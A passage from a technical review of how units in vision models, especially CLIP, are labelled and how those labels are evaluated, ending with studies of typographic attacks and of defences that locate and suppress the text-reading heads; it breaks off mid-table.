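Seven experiments covered two ImageNet classifiers (a vision transformer and a ResNet-50), two layers of a scene classifier, a bird classifier, and the last layers of two sizes of GPT-2. The eighth used CLIP ViT-B/32. It tested the outputs of a linear probe trained on CLIP's image vectors to detect 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, but didn't test any of CLIP's own neurons.

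In that experiment, as elsewhere, extra labels always lowered correlation but never lowered the score for top images. In the matching test on known units, both measures scored far below their averages, but correlation (0.47) still scored much higher than top images (0.11).

The failures on rare concepts follow from how the scores are calculated, so they apply to CLIP's neurons too. The ranking of the scores that passed may not hold for CLIP, because most units in the matching test were trained to detect a particular concept, whereas a hidden neuron in CLIP may respond to several things or to something that no short phrase describes. The best score for recognising a unit trained to detect goldfish might not be the best for a neuron that responds to both Philadelphia and people called Philip.

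### How well do real labels predict?

When researchers scored labels for randomly chosen hidden neurons on all kinds of images, the labels predicted the neurons' activation poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers and had online workers judge labels from five automatic methods. The average correlations between label and activation ranged from about 0.07 to 0.24. At 0.24, the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation (0.24²).

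A label's correlation with a unit's activity can't be expected to reach 1, because the label only gives the presence or absence of a concept, while activations vary in strength. Suppose a unit is active on every image that shows a rare concept and on no others, with strengths that follow an exponential distribution. Its correlation with a perfect label would be about 0.71. The workers' mistakes lower the measured correlations further, but they probably don't explain most of the gap between 0.24 and 0.71.

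Part of the gap arises because one concept is often not enough to describe a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead use weighted lists, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled. For a late layer of ResNet-50, these lists reached an average correlation of 0.38 on unseen images, with SigLIP as the judge, compared with 0.24 when the same method was limited to one concept. A longer description is harder to remember and check, but it may describe the neuron more accurately than a short label that predicts little.

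These figures come from classifiers, so we can't tell from them how well labels would predict the activity of the CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable. But they show that a paper should report a score on held-out images, even for a label that looks obvious. Cost used to be a reasonable excuse for leaving the score out, since Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three workers check every image for one label would cost about $600. With importance sampling, they had two workers check 90 images for 72 cents per label.

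### What statistics can guarantee

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a label's measured score could be from its true one. For P(firing | concept), the margin of error is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of images that show the concept, *m* is the number of labels the researcher considered, and δ is the acceptable risk that the margin is too small for at least one of them. The same formula works for P(concept | firing) if *n* is the number of images that make the unit fire, and for accuracy if *n* is the total number of images.

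Suppose 1,000 images show the concept and δ is 5%. If a computer chose the label from 20,000 words using those same images, the margin is 8.2 percentage points. If the researcher fixed the label beforehand, *m* is 1 and the margin is 4.3 points. Without held-out images, the researcher would need about 3.7 times as many images of the concept to reduce the margin from 8.2 to 4.3 points.

Even a large dataset can give an imprecise estimate of P(firing | concept) if the concept is rare. If one image in 1,000 shows Australia, the 200,000 scoring images in the earlier example contain only 200 pictures of it, and the formula gives a margin of almost 10 points. An ordinary 95% interval would have a margin of at most 7 points; the formula's is wider because it has to hold whatever the true share is. A test set of 10,000 images would contain only about ten pictures of Australia, too few to say much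 about P(firing | concept) by either method.

In simulations, accuracy needed the fewest images to estimate well, even for a rare concept, but it failed both of the earlier checks. The many images where the unit doesn't fire and the concept is absent dominate accuracy, so it is easy to estimate but hardly changes when the label is wrong.

If a computer picks the label with the highest measured score, that label's true score will be within 2*r* of the highest true score on the list, but even the best label on the list may be poor. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calculates p-values for links between neurons and concepts in models of tabular data, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. A link can also pass such a test even if the label predicts very little.

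Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on which images are in the dataset. They randomly draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and rerun an automatic labelling method. After 100 rounds, they list the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95 of the rounds. This produces a short list of possible labels instead of a single one.

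When the method CLIP-Dissect labeled neurons in ResNet-50, each neuron's most frequent label appeared in 67% of rounds on average, and it took about three labels to cover 90% of rounds. For a vision transformer, the figures were 51% and about six labels. Reporting only one label per neuron would hide this uncertainty.

The team proves that if the right label is among the candidates and scores better than every other by a clear margin, the list contains it with at least a certain probability. The calculation also treats the 100 rounds as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so if the original collection has no pictures of Australia in the rain, neither does any of the 100 new ones. If a neuron responds to a visual pattern that none of the 20,000 candidate words describes, the method may still return the same wrong word in nearly every round.

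## Can CLIP be trusted to name and judge its own units?

Labelling units by hand is slow. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to plot three CLIP neurons, so covering all 2,560 neurons in their layer at the same rate would take about 1.3 million images. CLIP can score how well any word fits any picture, so researchers save time by using it to suggest labels for units, and sometimes to judge whether those labels are good. If the units also belong to CLIP, a single mistake in the model can affect the unit, its label and the evaluation of that label.

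### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced a method with three inputs: a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. Its output is one word for each neuron. It works like this:

1. Use CLIP to compute the similarity between every image and every word.
2. Run the same images through the network and record each neuron's activation.
3. Give each neuron the word whose similarities best match its activations.

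The version of step 3 that worked best scores a word *t* by

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_x \log\big(1+w(x)\,[\,p(t\mid x)-1\,]\big)-\log p(t)$$

Here *p(t | x)* is the probability CLIP assigns to the word *t*, out of all the words in the list, for image *x*. The weight *w(x)* is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most strongly, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. The word therefore has to fit most of the top 100 images, but one odd image can't rule it out. The last term penalises words that fit the top images of many neurons in the layer.

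The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection, an older method that needs images with hand-labelled pixels, took over four hours. It also did well on neurons whose function is known. Given ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the word list, it correctly named 95% of the neurons in an ImageNet classifier's last layer. A simpler version, which compared activations and similarities across all the images, named only 16% correctly.

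The successful version uses 100 of 50,000 images, and its labels describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels fit images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but that many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the labels.

### How TEXTSPAN picks captions

TEXTSPAN, which Gandelsman and colleagues designed for attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers, uses a head's output directly. The model's final projection maps this output into the same space as the captions. TEXTSPAN takes the head's outputs $c_k$ on many images and the vectors $r_j$ of a pool of captions, and returns an ordered list of captions, up to 60 per head in the experiments.

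The algorithm first finds the caption whose dot product with the head's output varies most from image to image. It then subtracts that caption's direction from every output:

$$b=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{Var}_k(c_k\cdot r_j),\qquad u=\frac{r_b}{\|r_b\|},\qquad c_k^{\text{new}}=c_k-(c_k\cdot u)\,u$$

Here *b* is the chosen caption and *u* is its vector, scaled to length 1. The algorithm subtracts the same direction from the remaining captions and repeats the search. Without the subtraction, the list might fill up with paraphrases of "a red image".

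TEXTSPAN produces a list of captions for each head, and a person has to decide whether the list has a theme. One head's list began with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and the team called it a "shapes" head. Another head's list began with a police car, a picture taken in Laos and a remote alpine chalet.

To test the lists, the team kept only the part of each late head's output that its 60 captions could express, and replaced everything else in the image vector with its average. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. The captions also did better than the same number of common words or random directions. However, the classification relies on captions too, which gives directions taken from captions an advantage. The result shows that the 60 directions together keep most of the information needed for the task, but a particular caption could still poorly describe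 what the head responds to.

### When the right word is missing

Neither method can return a word or caption that isn't on its list. Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect by labeling the same last-layer neurons with different lists. They then used a text-only language model to compare each label with the correct class name. The average similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. For a hidden neuron in CLIP, nobody knows which list contains the right word, or whether any does.

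When the right word is missing from the list, the unit gets the next best word, so the results don't show that anything is missing. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, although "stripes" was on the list for other neurons. Another neuron responded to white backgrounds, but its label did not reflect this. A third was labelled "music", although neither the authors nor human annotators could find a clear concept in its images.

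One remedy is to reject labels with low scores. Oikarinen and Weng rated how well labels fitted the neurons and chose a cutoff at which the accepted labels had an average rating of 0.75. About 78% of neurons in one network and 70% in another had labels that passed. These shares depend on the cutoff, so they don't measure how many neurons have a clear meaning.

Gandelsman and colleagues built TEXTSPAN's pool of descriptions by asking ChatGPT for general image descriptions, looking at the first results, and then requesting more captions of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This was a sensible way to get more detail, but it makes heads for colours and letters easier to recognise than heads for properties that nobody thought to add. They acknowledge that some heads may lack a clear role only because the pool lacks the right descriptions. Someone could test this by removing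 all the colour captions and checking whether the "colours" head starts to look incoherent or acquires a different, equally convincing theme.

### Errors that the unit and the judge share

CLIP-Dissect's published tests use CLIP to label units in other networks. CLIP's mistakes can produce wrong labels there too, but the network being labeled doesn't necessarily share those mistakes. It probably does share them when CLIP labels its own units.

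When a model judges which images show a concept, the number of mistakes it makes matters much less than whether they fall on the images that make the unit fire. Suppose that 1,000 images out of 100,000 show a pizza, and another 1,000 show only the printed word, on menus and shop signs. A CLIP unit fires on exactly the 1,000 images of the printed word. If CLIP is also the judge and treats the printed word as a pizza, it will count all 2,000 images as showing the concept, and P(concept | firing) will come out at 100% when the true figure is 0%. A judge that made just as many mistakes, but at random among the 99,000 images without a pizza, would wrongly accept about ten of the unit's images, giving a figure of about 1%.

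Cultural associations could also lead CLIP to give a wrong label a high score. If CLIP places portraits of black people close to the names of African countries, "Ghana" would score well as a label for the East Africa neuron even when the portraits that activate the neuron were taken in Chicago. Someone using CLIP to check the label could then miss the bias they were looking for. Using SigLIP instead might help a little, but it also learned from web captions and may have learned many of the same associations.

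Two models can rank labeling methods differently even when both only compare words. Oikarinen and Weng scored labels from two older methods by their similarity to the correct class names. With CLIP's text encoder, MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons, scored slightly higher than Network Dissection (0.708 against 0.693). MILAN scored lower when they used the text-only model (0.279 against 0.295). The gaps are small, but a paper that used only one of these models could have reported either method as better, depending on which model it used.

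### Does the shared space make the labels meaningful?

One could argue that CLIP's text encoder is the right tool for naming its units, because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. If a unit that responds to the printed word "pizza" raises the score for the caption "a photo of a pizza", then "pizza" correctly describes the unit's effect on the output, even when the image shows no pizza.

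This is a good defence of a claim about what a unit *does*, but it doesn't support the claim that the unit fires for pizzas, which is how most readers would understand the label. The defence also works better for TEXTSPAN, which compares captions with what a head adds to the output, than for CLIP-Dissect, which is based only on when a neuron is active.

It also assumes that images and text with the same meaning use the same directions in the shared space. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against this. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's image and text vectors together, most features responded only to images or only to text. An image and its caption can evidently match without activating the same features, so if no text activates a feature, the nearest caption may be only a rough guide to what it represents.

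A practical test by Gandelsman and colleagues is more favourable. They used the Waterbirds dataset, in which CLIP tends to misclassify water birds pictured on land and land birds pictured on water. They used the TEXTSPAN captions to pick out heads that seemed to represent locations, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. In CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. They measured accuracy against the dataset's bird labels, not CLIP's own judgements. The result supports the broad label "location" for these heads as a group, but not a caption such as "Picture taken in Cyprus" for a single direction within one of them.

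### Asking people

Oikarinen and Weng had online workers rate CLIP-Dissect's labels for neurons in two ResNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. They sampled 200 random neurons from each of five layers, or used every neuron if a layer had fewer than 200. Three workers compared each neuron's label with the ten images that activated the neuron most, then rated their agreement with the label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

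The method's labels received an average rating of 3.57 on a five-point scale, between "neutral" and "agree". Labels drawn at random from the word list, tested on ten neurons per layer, averaged 2.61. The method's labels were clearly better than random, but by less than a point. Ratings were highest for the earliest layer, at 3.83 and 3.90.

People don't share CLIP's particular confusions, but these workers saw only the images that most activated each unit, and those images can't show that a label is too broad. People can also be misled by things that usually appear together. For one early-layer neuron, both CLIP-Dissect and human annotators chose "underwater", though the authors thought "blue" was closer.

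The ratings may also be too optimistic for CLIP. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested people's understanding of SAE features from six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Features from the four general-purpose models, including CLIP and SigLIP, were consistently harder to interpret than those from the two models trained on labelled images.

### Using images that people have already annotated

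Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test SAE features against existing human annotations, so they need no judgments from CLIP or new raters. They trained the SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14's image vectors. The annotations cover 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each attribute, a computer finds the feature whose firing best agrees with the annotations, as measured by F1.

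It can also build a set of up to three features. After picking one feature, it removes the images that feature covers and looks for another that covers the rest. These sets consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. A label such as "striped belly" may therefore fit a group of features but no single feature in the group. Even the sets did much worse than a simple classifier trained to find the same attributes in CLIP's vectors, so CLIP represents many attributes that the SAEs fail to isolate.

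The team then checked the matches on edited photographs. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene. People reviewed every edited scene, but only those edited birds that a classifier had flagged, and the authors estimate that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs are faulty. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

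where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched features fire, after adding or removing the attribute. If they switch on in 40% of the additions, switch off in 30% of the removals, and never change in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

Features that matched the annotations well did not always respond well to the edits. For one type of SAE trained on the birds, larger sets of learned features matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 features, but responded much worse to the edits. Across the SAEs trained on everyday scenes, the annotation and edit scores were almost unrelated when the computer used sets of features, and negatively correlated when it used single features.

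Human annotations avoid the circularity of using CLIP to judge its own units, because a person wouldn't label a menu as a pizza. But they are still limited to a fixed word list, so a feature that consistently tracks something outside the 312 attributes will look meaningless.

### A language model as the judge

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model to write labels and test them. They examined SAE features from SigLIP and two other image encoders, but not CLIP. The procedure divides each image into 16 patches, and the model LLaVA describes each patch. Google's Gemma model then writes a label from the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top images. It uses that label to predict the activations on patches from five more top images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between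 the predicted and actual activations.

The average scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. The paper also gives other common metrics for each combination. Their correlations with the judge's score, calculated from these published averages, are all weak:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | −0.33 |
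| Reconstruction (R²) | How accurately the SAE rebuilds the encoder's vectors | 0.22 |
| Coherence | Similarity of the two most alike feature directions | −0.16 |
| OOD score | Distance of feature directions from real image data | 0.04 |

If these metrics all tracked interpretability, the first two correlations would be strongly positive and the last two strongly negative. The metrics don't agree with one another either. The correlation between the monosemanticity score and reconstruction is −0.18. Chiaburu and colleagues found only three pairs of metrics with a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those had the opposite sign from what they expected.

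Part of the disagreement may come from how the paper calculates the monosemanticity score. Its formula adds up the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by the feature's activations on both images, and divides by the number of pairs in the whole dataset. A feature that fires at full strength on only 1% of images would score about 0.0001 (0.01²), even if those images were identical. A feature that fires at half strength on every image would score 0.05 if the average similarity were 0.2. The metric therefore gives higher scores to features that fire often. Consistent with this, the sparsest SAEs got some of the lowest monosemanticity scores but did well with the language-model judge.

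The judge tests labels on a mixture of top and random images, which often fails to reveal that a label is too broad. Working with patches helps somewhat, because parts of a top image may lack the concept. LLaVA also uses a CLIP image encoder, so if CLIP confuses a word with an object, the confusion could enter the descriptions that Gemma reads.

To check the judge against people, the authors gave 16 participants the same task for two features, branches and water. The participants' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.62 across 14 images (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but two features are too few to show that the judge would rank hundreds of features as people would. The judge predicted the activations better than the participants did, with correlations of 0.66 versus 0.51 for branches and 0.88 versus 0.63 for water.

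Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, argue that CLIP similarity can't establish that a label is faithful. Instead of using written descriptions, they have GPT-4.1 look at held-out images and decide which ones fit the label. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing images, labels for SAE features reached an F1 of about 67% to 71% at best, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 was also the main model writing the labels, so this test could be circular too. But on a set of artificial faces, it scored labels written by another model, Qwen3-VL, about the same, so there is little sign that it favoured its own. The features came from encoders other than CLIP, but the same test would be easy to run on CLIP's features.

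### Training CLIP to have features with names

Qin and colleagues changed CLIP's training so that the final image and text vectors would consist of sparse features. They added a ReLU and enlarged the vectors from 768 numbers to 55,296. In the sparser of their two large models, only about 0.5% of the features are active at a time. That model averaged 75.1% on six classification benchmarks, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but was worse at retrieving images from captions.

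Each feature can respond to both images and text, so the team names it using the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619. This tests the shared space more fairly than choosing the nearest caption, because the words and images activate the feature separately and might not match. The paper says they match for most features, but supports this with examples and gives no figure. Some examples also show how a name could mislead. One feature's top images show British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. The team summarized this feature as "British", a better label than the single strongest word would have been.

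The paper compares its features with those of existing SAEs using Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. The sparser model scored 0.56 on ImageNet, against 0.52 for two SAEs and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. But OpenAI's original CLIP computes the similarities, so if it places a pizza and a sign saying "pizza" close together, a feature that mixes them will score high.

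The team also tested the names by intervention. They connected the model to a chatbot, switched off the features that an image's correct label activated most, and switched on those for a random other label. The chatbot's descriptions moved away from the correct label and towards the random one, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. Features chosen by their response to words therefore affect how the chatbot describes images. Changing too many features at high strength made the chatbot's answers break down. The team cautions that its findings on these models don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP, whose features did not develop under the same constraint.

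## Does the unit respond to the concept or to something that comes with it?

A photograph of a taxi usually shows a street as well, and often the word "taxi" on the roof. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 taxi photographs in a collection include the word, and that another 100 photographs show the word without a taxi, on airport signs for instance. A unit that responds only to the printed word would score

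$$P(\text{taxi}\mid\text{firing})=\frac{800}{900}\approx 89\%,\qquad P(\text{firing}\mid\text{taxi})=\frac{800}{1{,}000}=80\%$$

These would be excellent scores for a taxi unit. Held-out images would give much the same result, because the taxis in them also have the word "taxi" on them.

Someone who suspected that the unit responds to the word "taxi" could check the 200 photographs of taxis without the word and find that the unit does not activate. But this only works for accompanying features that somebody has thought of, and those 200 photographs may differ in other ways, such as being taken at night or in another country. Some things also hardly ever appear without their names. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that neural networks come to confuse objects with words because products, signs and labels put the word right next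 to the object.

Controlled images can separate a concept from things that usually appear with it. To test whether a unit responds to taxis or to the word "taxi", an experimenter can paint out only the word in a photograph of a taxi and compare the unit's activations on the original and edited copies. Writing "taxi" on a van in another photograph tests whether the unit responds to the word without a taxi. The street can't explain a difference in activation between two copies of a photograph if it is the same in both.

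Editing can leave traces of its own, such as a smudge where the word used to be. A dummy edit helps here: the experimenter repaints a patch of the same size somewhere unimportant. If *a* is the unit's activation and there are *n* photographs, the effect of the word is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a\big(x_i^{\text{dummy}}\big)-a\big(x_i^{\text{erased}}\big)\Big]$$

The comparison is between two edited copies, so damage that any edit would cause should mostly cancel out.

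### Erasing the object

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, checked labels for neurons in a ResNet-50 image classifier, not CLIP. For each label, they used an image generator to remove the matching object from photographs of places while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of neuron 1564 to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron.

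In these pictures, then, the background alone doesn't make the neurons fire. The test is less informative about things that disappear along with the object. Erasing a steam train also erases its plume of white smoke, so neuron 549 might be responding to the smoke. Erasing only the smoke would help to check this.

The team acknowledges that the generator sometimes fails to remove the object or damages the picture. The label may therefore be wrong if the activation stays high, but the object may also still be partly there, and a drop in activation may be due to the damage. The paper's main text illustrates the test with these three neurons and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often LINE's labels would pass. A larger test could include dummy edits and have someone who can't see the activations reject the bad edits first.

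### Generating pictures of the label

CoSy, the method of Kopf and colleagues, starts from the label instead of a photograph, comparing a neuron's activations on generated pictures of the label with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is AUC, here the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference,

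$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

where each *ā* is an average activation and *s* is the standard deviation on the control photographs. The scores easily separate right labels from random ones. For output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

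They are much worse at distinguishing the right label from one that is too narrow. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for dogs, 6 for cats and 0 for everything else, and that dogs and cats each make up 2% of the control photographs. If the generator draws equal numbers of dogs and cats when asked for a pet, "pet" gets a MAD of 4.7 and "dog" gets 6.0. AUC is also slightly higher for "dog", at 0.98 compared with 0.97. The label "dog" leaves out half of what the unit responds to, but neither score penalises this, because the cats in the control set activate the unit less than the generated dogs do.

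LINE probably shares this preference because it chooses labels in a similar way. A language model proposes labels, an image generator draws five pictures of each, and the label with the highest average activation wins. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise that CoSy may favour specific labels, so they also measured how well each label predicts activations on real photographs, using SigLIP to score how well each photograph matched the label. Of the four methods they compared, LINE did best overall on both tests. Its labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, but their average correlation with activations on real photographs was only about 0.05.

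Generated pictures also don't isolate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. The generator learned from pictures in which steam trains appear with rails, smoke and countryside, so it will probably draw all of them. The generator's style can also affect scores. LINE's CoSy scores fell when it used a different generator from the one in CoSy, but its scores on real photographs stayed about the same.

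A generator is more useful as a control if the experimenter asks for unusual combinations, such as a steam train with no smoke and a diesel train with plenty of it. Someone then has to check that the pictures match the request. Kopf and colleagues warn that generators can depict abstract labels such as "white objects" poorly, in which case a low score might be due to the generator.

### Maps and place names

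Goh and colleagues recommend testing a region neuron on several maps and on local place names. Using several maps helps to rule out the colours or layout of any one map as the cause of the response. The names help to rule out the shape of the coastline, which is a plausible cause because the neurons seem to respond most strongly to maps around distinctive features such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in Australia and the Gulf of Guinea in Africa. If a neuron responds to both an unlabelled map and a printed name, it is hard to explain both responses by a visual feature that the two images share.

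The "angel" neuron responds to California on a map and to the words "Los Angeles", so it would be mistaken for a California neuron if that were the only city name the tester tried. A better test would add "Sacramento" and "Fresno", which have nothing to do with angels. City names of similar length from other regions would show whether a neuron responds to place names in general.

A neuron can also fail to respond to something its label covers without the label being wrong. Some region neurons, including those for New York and for Israel and Palestine, may not respond to a world map because the region is too small on it. The general United States neuron usually doesn't fire for the names of American cities, although the Europe neuron does fire for European cities. More specific neurons, such as the one for the West Coast, seem to respond to the American cities instead. The label "United States"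 may therefore fit the neuron's response to the country as a whole without being a good guide to its response to "Seattle".

### Writing "trash" on a photograph

Typographic attacks are the best-known experiments with controlled images in CLIP. Goh and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and printed a word on each one eight times, in the same places and font. Before the attack, a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the probe's top choice from another class to the target class.

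| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% | Looking at neurons |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% | Looking at neurons |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% | Looking at neurons |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. Clutter alone might lower the classifier's accuracy, but it is very unlikely to make the classifier label 95% of all kinds of photographs as waste containers. The image encoder evidently responds to the written words, and it does more than match their spelling to class names, because "meow" is not the name of any ImageNet class. The team was looking for attacks that work, so these success rates don't apply to words in general.

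CLIP has a neuron that responds to waste containers and to the word "trash", and writing "trash" on a photograph makes the model classify it as a waste container. This doesn't show that the neuron causes the change in classification, because adding the word changes the activations of many neurons at once. The team also found six effective attacks (rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library) by trying short class names, without looking at any neuron. One of these, "shark", worked better than two of the three attacks that came from neurons. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images, which is a fact about the whole model.

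A direct test would keep the word in the picture but hold the waste container neuron at the activation it had on the original photograph. If the classifier still chose "waste container", the word would have to be affecting it by some other route. If the attack stopped working, the neuron would be necessary for it, provided that holding other neurons at their original activations didn't stop it too.

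Models other than those from 2021 are also vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which typographic attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Researchers have looked for the parts of CLIP that cause this vulnerability, but mostly in vision transformers, so their results can't show what the waste container neuron does in a ResNet.

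### Separating spelling from meaning

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested how strongly CLIP's image encoder associates printed words with the things they name. They gave it photographs and pictures of printed class names, then matched each photograph to the most similar name without using the text encoder. The match was correct for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. So the encoder links a picture of a word to the thing it names, but far more weakly than CLIP links photographs to captions.

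They then tested whether CLIP could read meaningless text by making pictures of 20,000 random strings of letters, such as "vfnpcd", and having CLIP match each picture to one of the 20,000 strings. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. CLIP had probably never seen most of these strings, so it must be able to use the letters themselves. This suggested that a researcher might be able to remove CLIP's ability to read and keep its other abilities.

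To try this, the team trained a matrix that reduces CLIP's image and text vectors from 512 numbers to 256. The training data included ImageNet photographs with and without added words. Training pushed the vector for each photograph towards the vector for its copy with a word on it, and pushed the vectors for pictures of words away from those for the words themselves. On 180 real photographs of objects with misleading words attached, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell substantially, from 56.7% to 50.4%.

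This matrix separates written from visual information in CLIP's final vector, but it doesn't identify a unit that responds to written words. Each of its 256 outputs combines all 512 numbers in that vector, and it is applied only after the encoder's neurons and heads have produced the vector.

### Removing the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at different layers of the encoder to identify the added word from the class token, the vector that becomes CLIP's image vector. The probes did poorly in early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were more than 99% accurate by the end. Attention layers made the word easier to identify, while MLP blocks tended to make it harder. The team therefore searched only among attention heads, so their results don't rule out a role for MLP neurons.

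To find candidates, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. The score for a head is

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}(x)}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch *t* of image *x*. The lower sum covers all the patches and the upper one only those with text. A head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score well. The next step should exclude most such heads, because it tests them on photographs with words in random places:

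1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and set what it adds to the class token to zero.
2. If this doesn't improve accuracy on photographs with misleading words, put the head back and try the next one.
3. If it does, keep the head switched off, unless the total cost on ordinary photographs has reached one percentage point.
4. Stop when the cost reaches that limit or after ten unhelpful heads in a row.

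The procedure removed 8 to 29 heads from each of five models, or 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's heads. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points. Without the added words, accuracy on the same classes fell by less than one point, except in the smallest model, where it rose slightly. On a harder task, identifying types of aircraft, one model lost 1.7 points. The largest drop was in recognising printed words, where the models lost roughly 9 to 30 points, as we should expect if these heads carry information about text.

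The team also adjusted the heads gradually instead of switching them off. The more they directed the class token's attention to itself and away from the picture, the less effective the attacks became. This is good causal evidence about the heads as a group, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

A controlled image can introduce a new confusion, as one check shows. In the smallest model, the head with the highest score attended more to photographs with added words than to ordinary ones. It also attended strongly to some ordinary photographs, many of which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets did so perfectly, but it often classified photographs with real writing as having no text. It had learned to recognise the experimenters' way of adding words, which used only three fonts. The head separated the two sets less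 accurately but responded to text more generally.

### A successful defence may not reveal the cause

Hufe and colleagues compared their method with a much simpler one, which blurs any text that ordinary text-detection software finds. Blurring gave higher accuracy under attack in all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than about 0.3 points. But blurring doesn't show which parts of CLIP read the text, so a method's success in protecting the model doesn't by itself show that it has found the mechanism.

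In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), changing about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons lowered the success rate of typographic attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%. These neurons produce unusually large vectors at certain patches. The researchers used text-detection software to find the writing, then made the neurons put their large vectors there, which masked the text inside the network. Covering the text in the picture itself worked just as well, lowering the attack success rate to 7.6%. The drop is therefore not evidence that the neurons read text, and they could presumably hide other content, such as a dog, in the same way.

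### Finding the heads without labels

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for text-reading heads without using the classes of the photographs. They trained a network similar to an SAE on the last fifth of each model's layers, with a separate set of features for every head, and gave each feature two scores. The first, Clarity, is the similarity between the images that activate the feature. Images that activate a duck feature are similar, while those that activate a printed-text feature have little in common besides the text. For the second score, they added text to photographs and estimated how much of the feature's activation came from the patches containing it.

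They averaged the scores for each head, picked out the heads with extreme values, and stopped those heads from passing anything from the picture to the class token. When they chose the heads by Clarity, accuracy on photographs with misleading words attached rose from an average of 45.6% to 82.4% across five CLIP models. The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.0 point on average, but by 3.3 points in the largest model. They reduced this loss by suppressing a head only when its output was larger than is usual for a picture without text. The average loss then fell to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the photographs with misleading words also fell, to 76.8%.

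All three studies tested their methods on photographs from the collection that Materzyńska and colleagues made.

| Study | What it removes | Accuracy with misleading words | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
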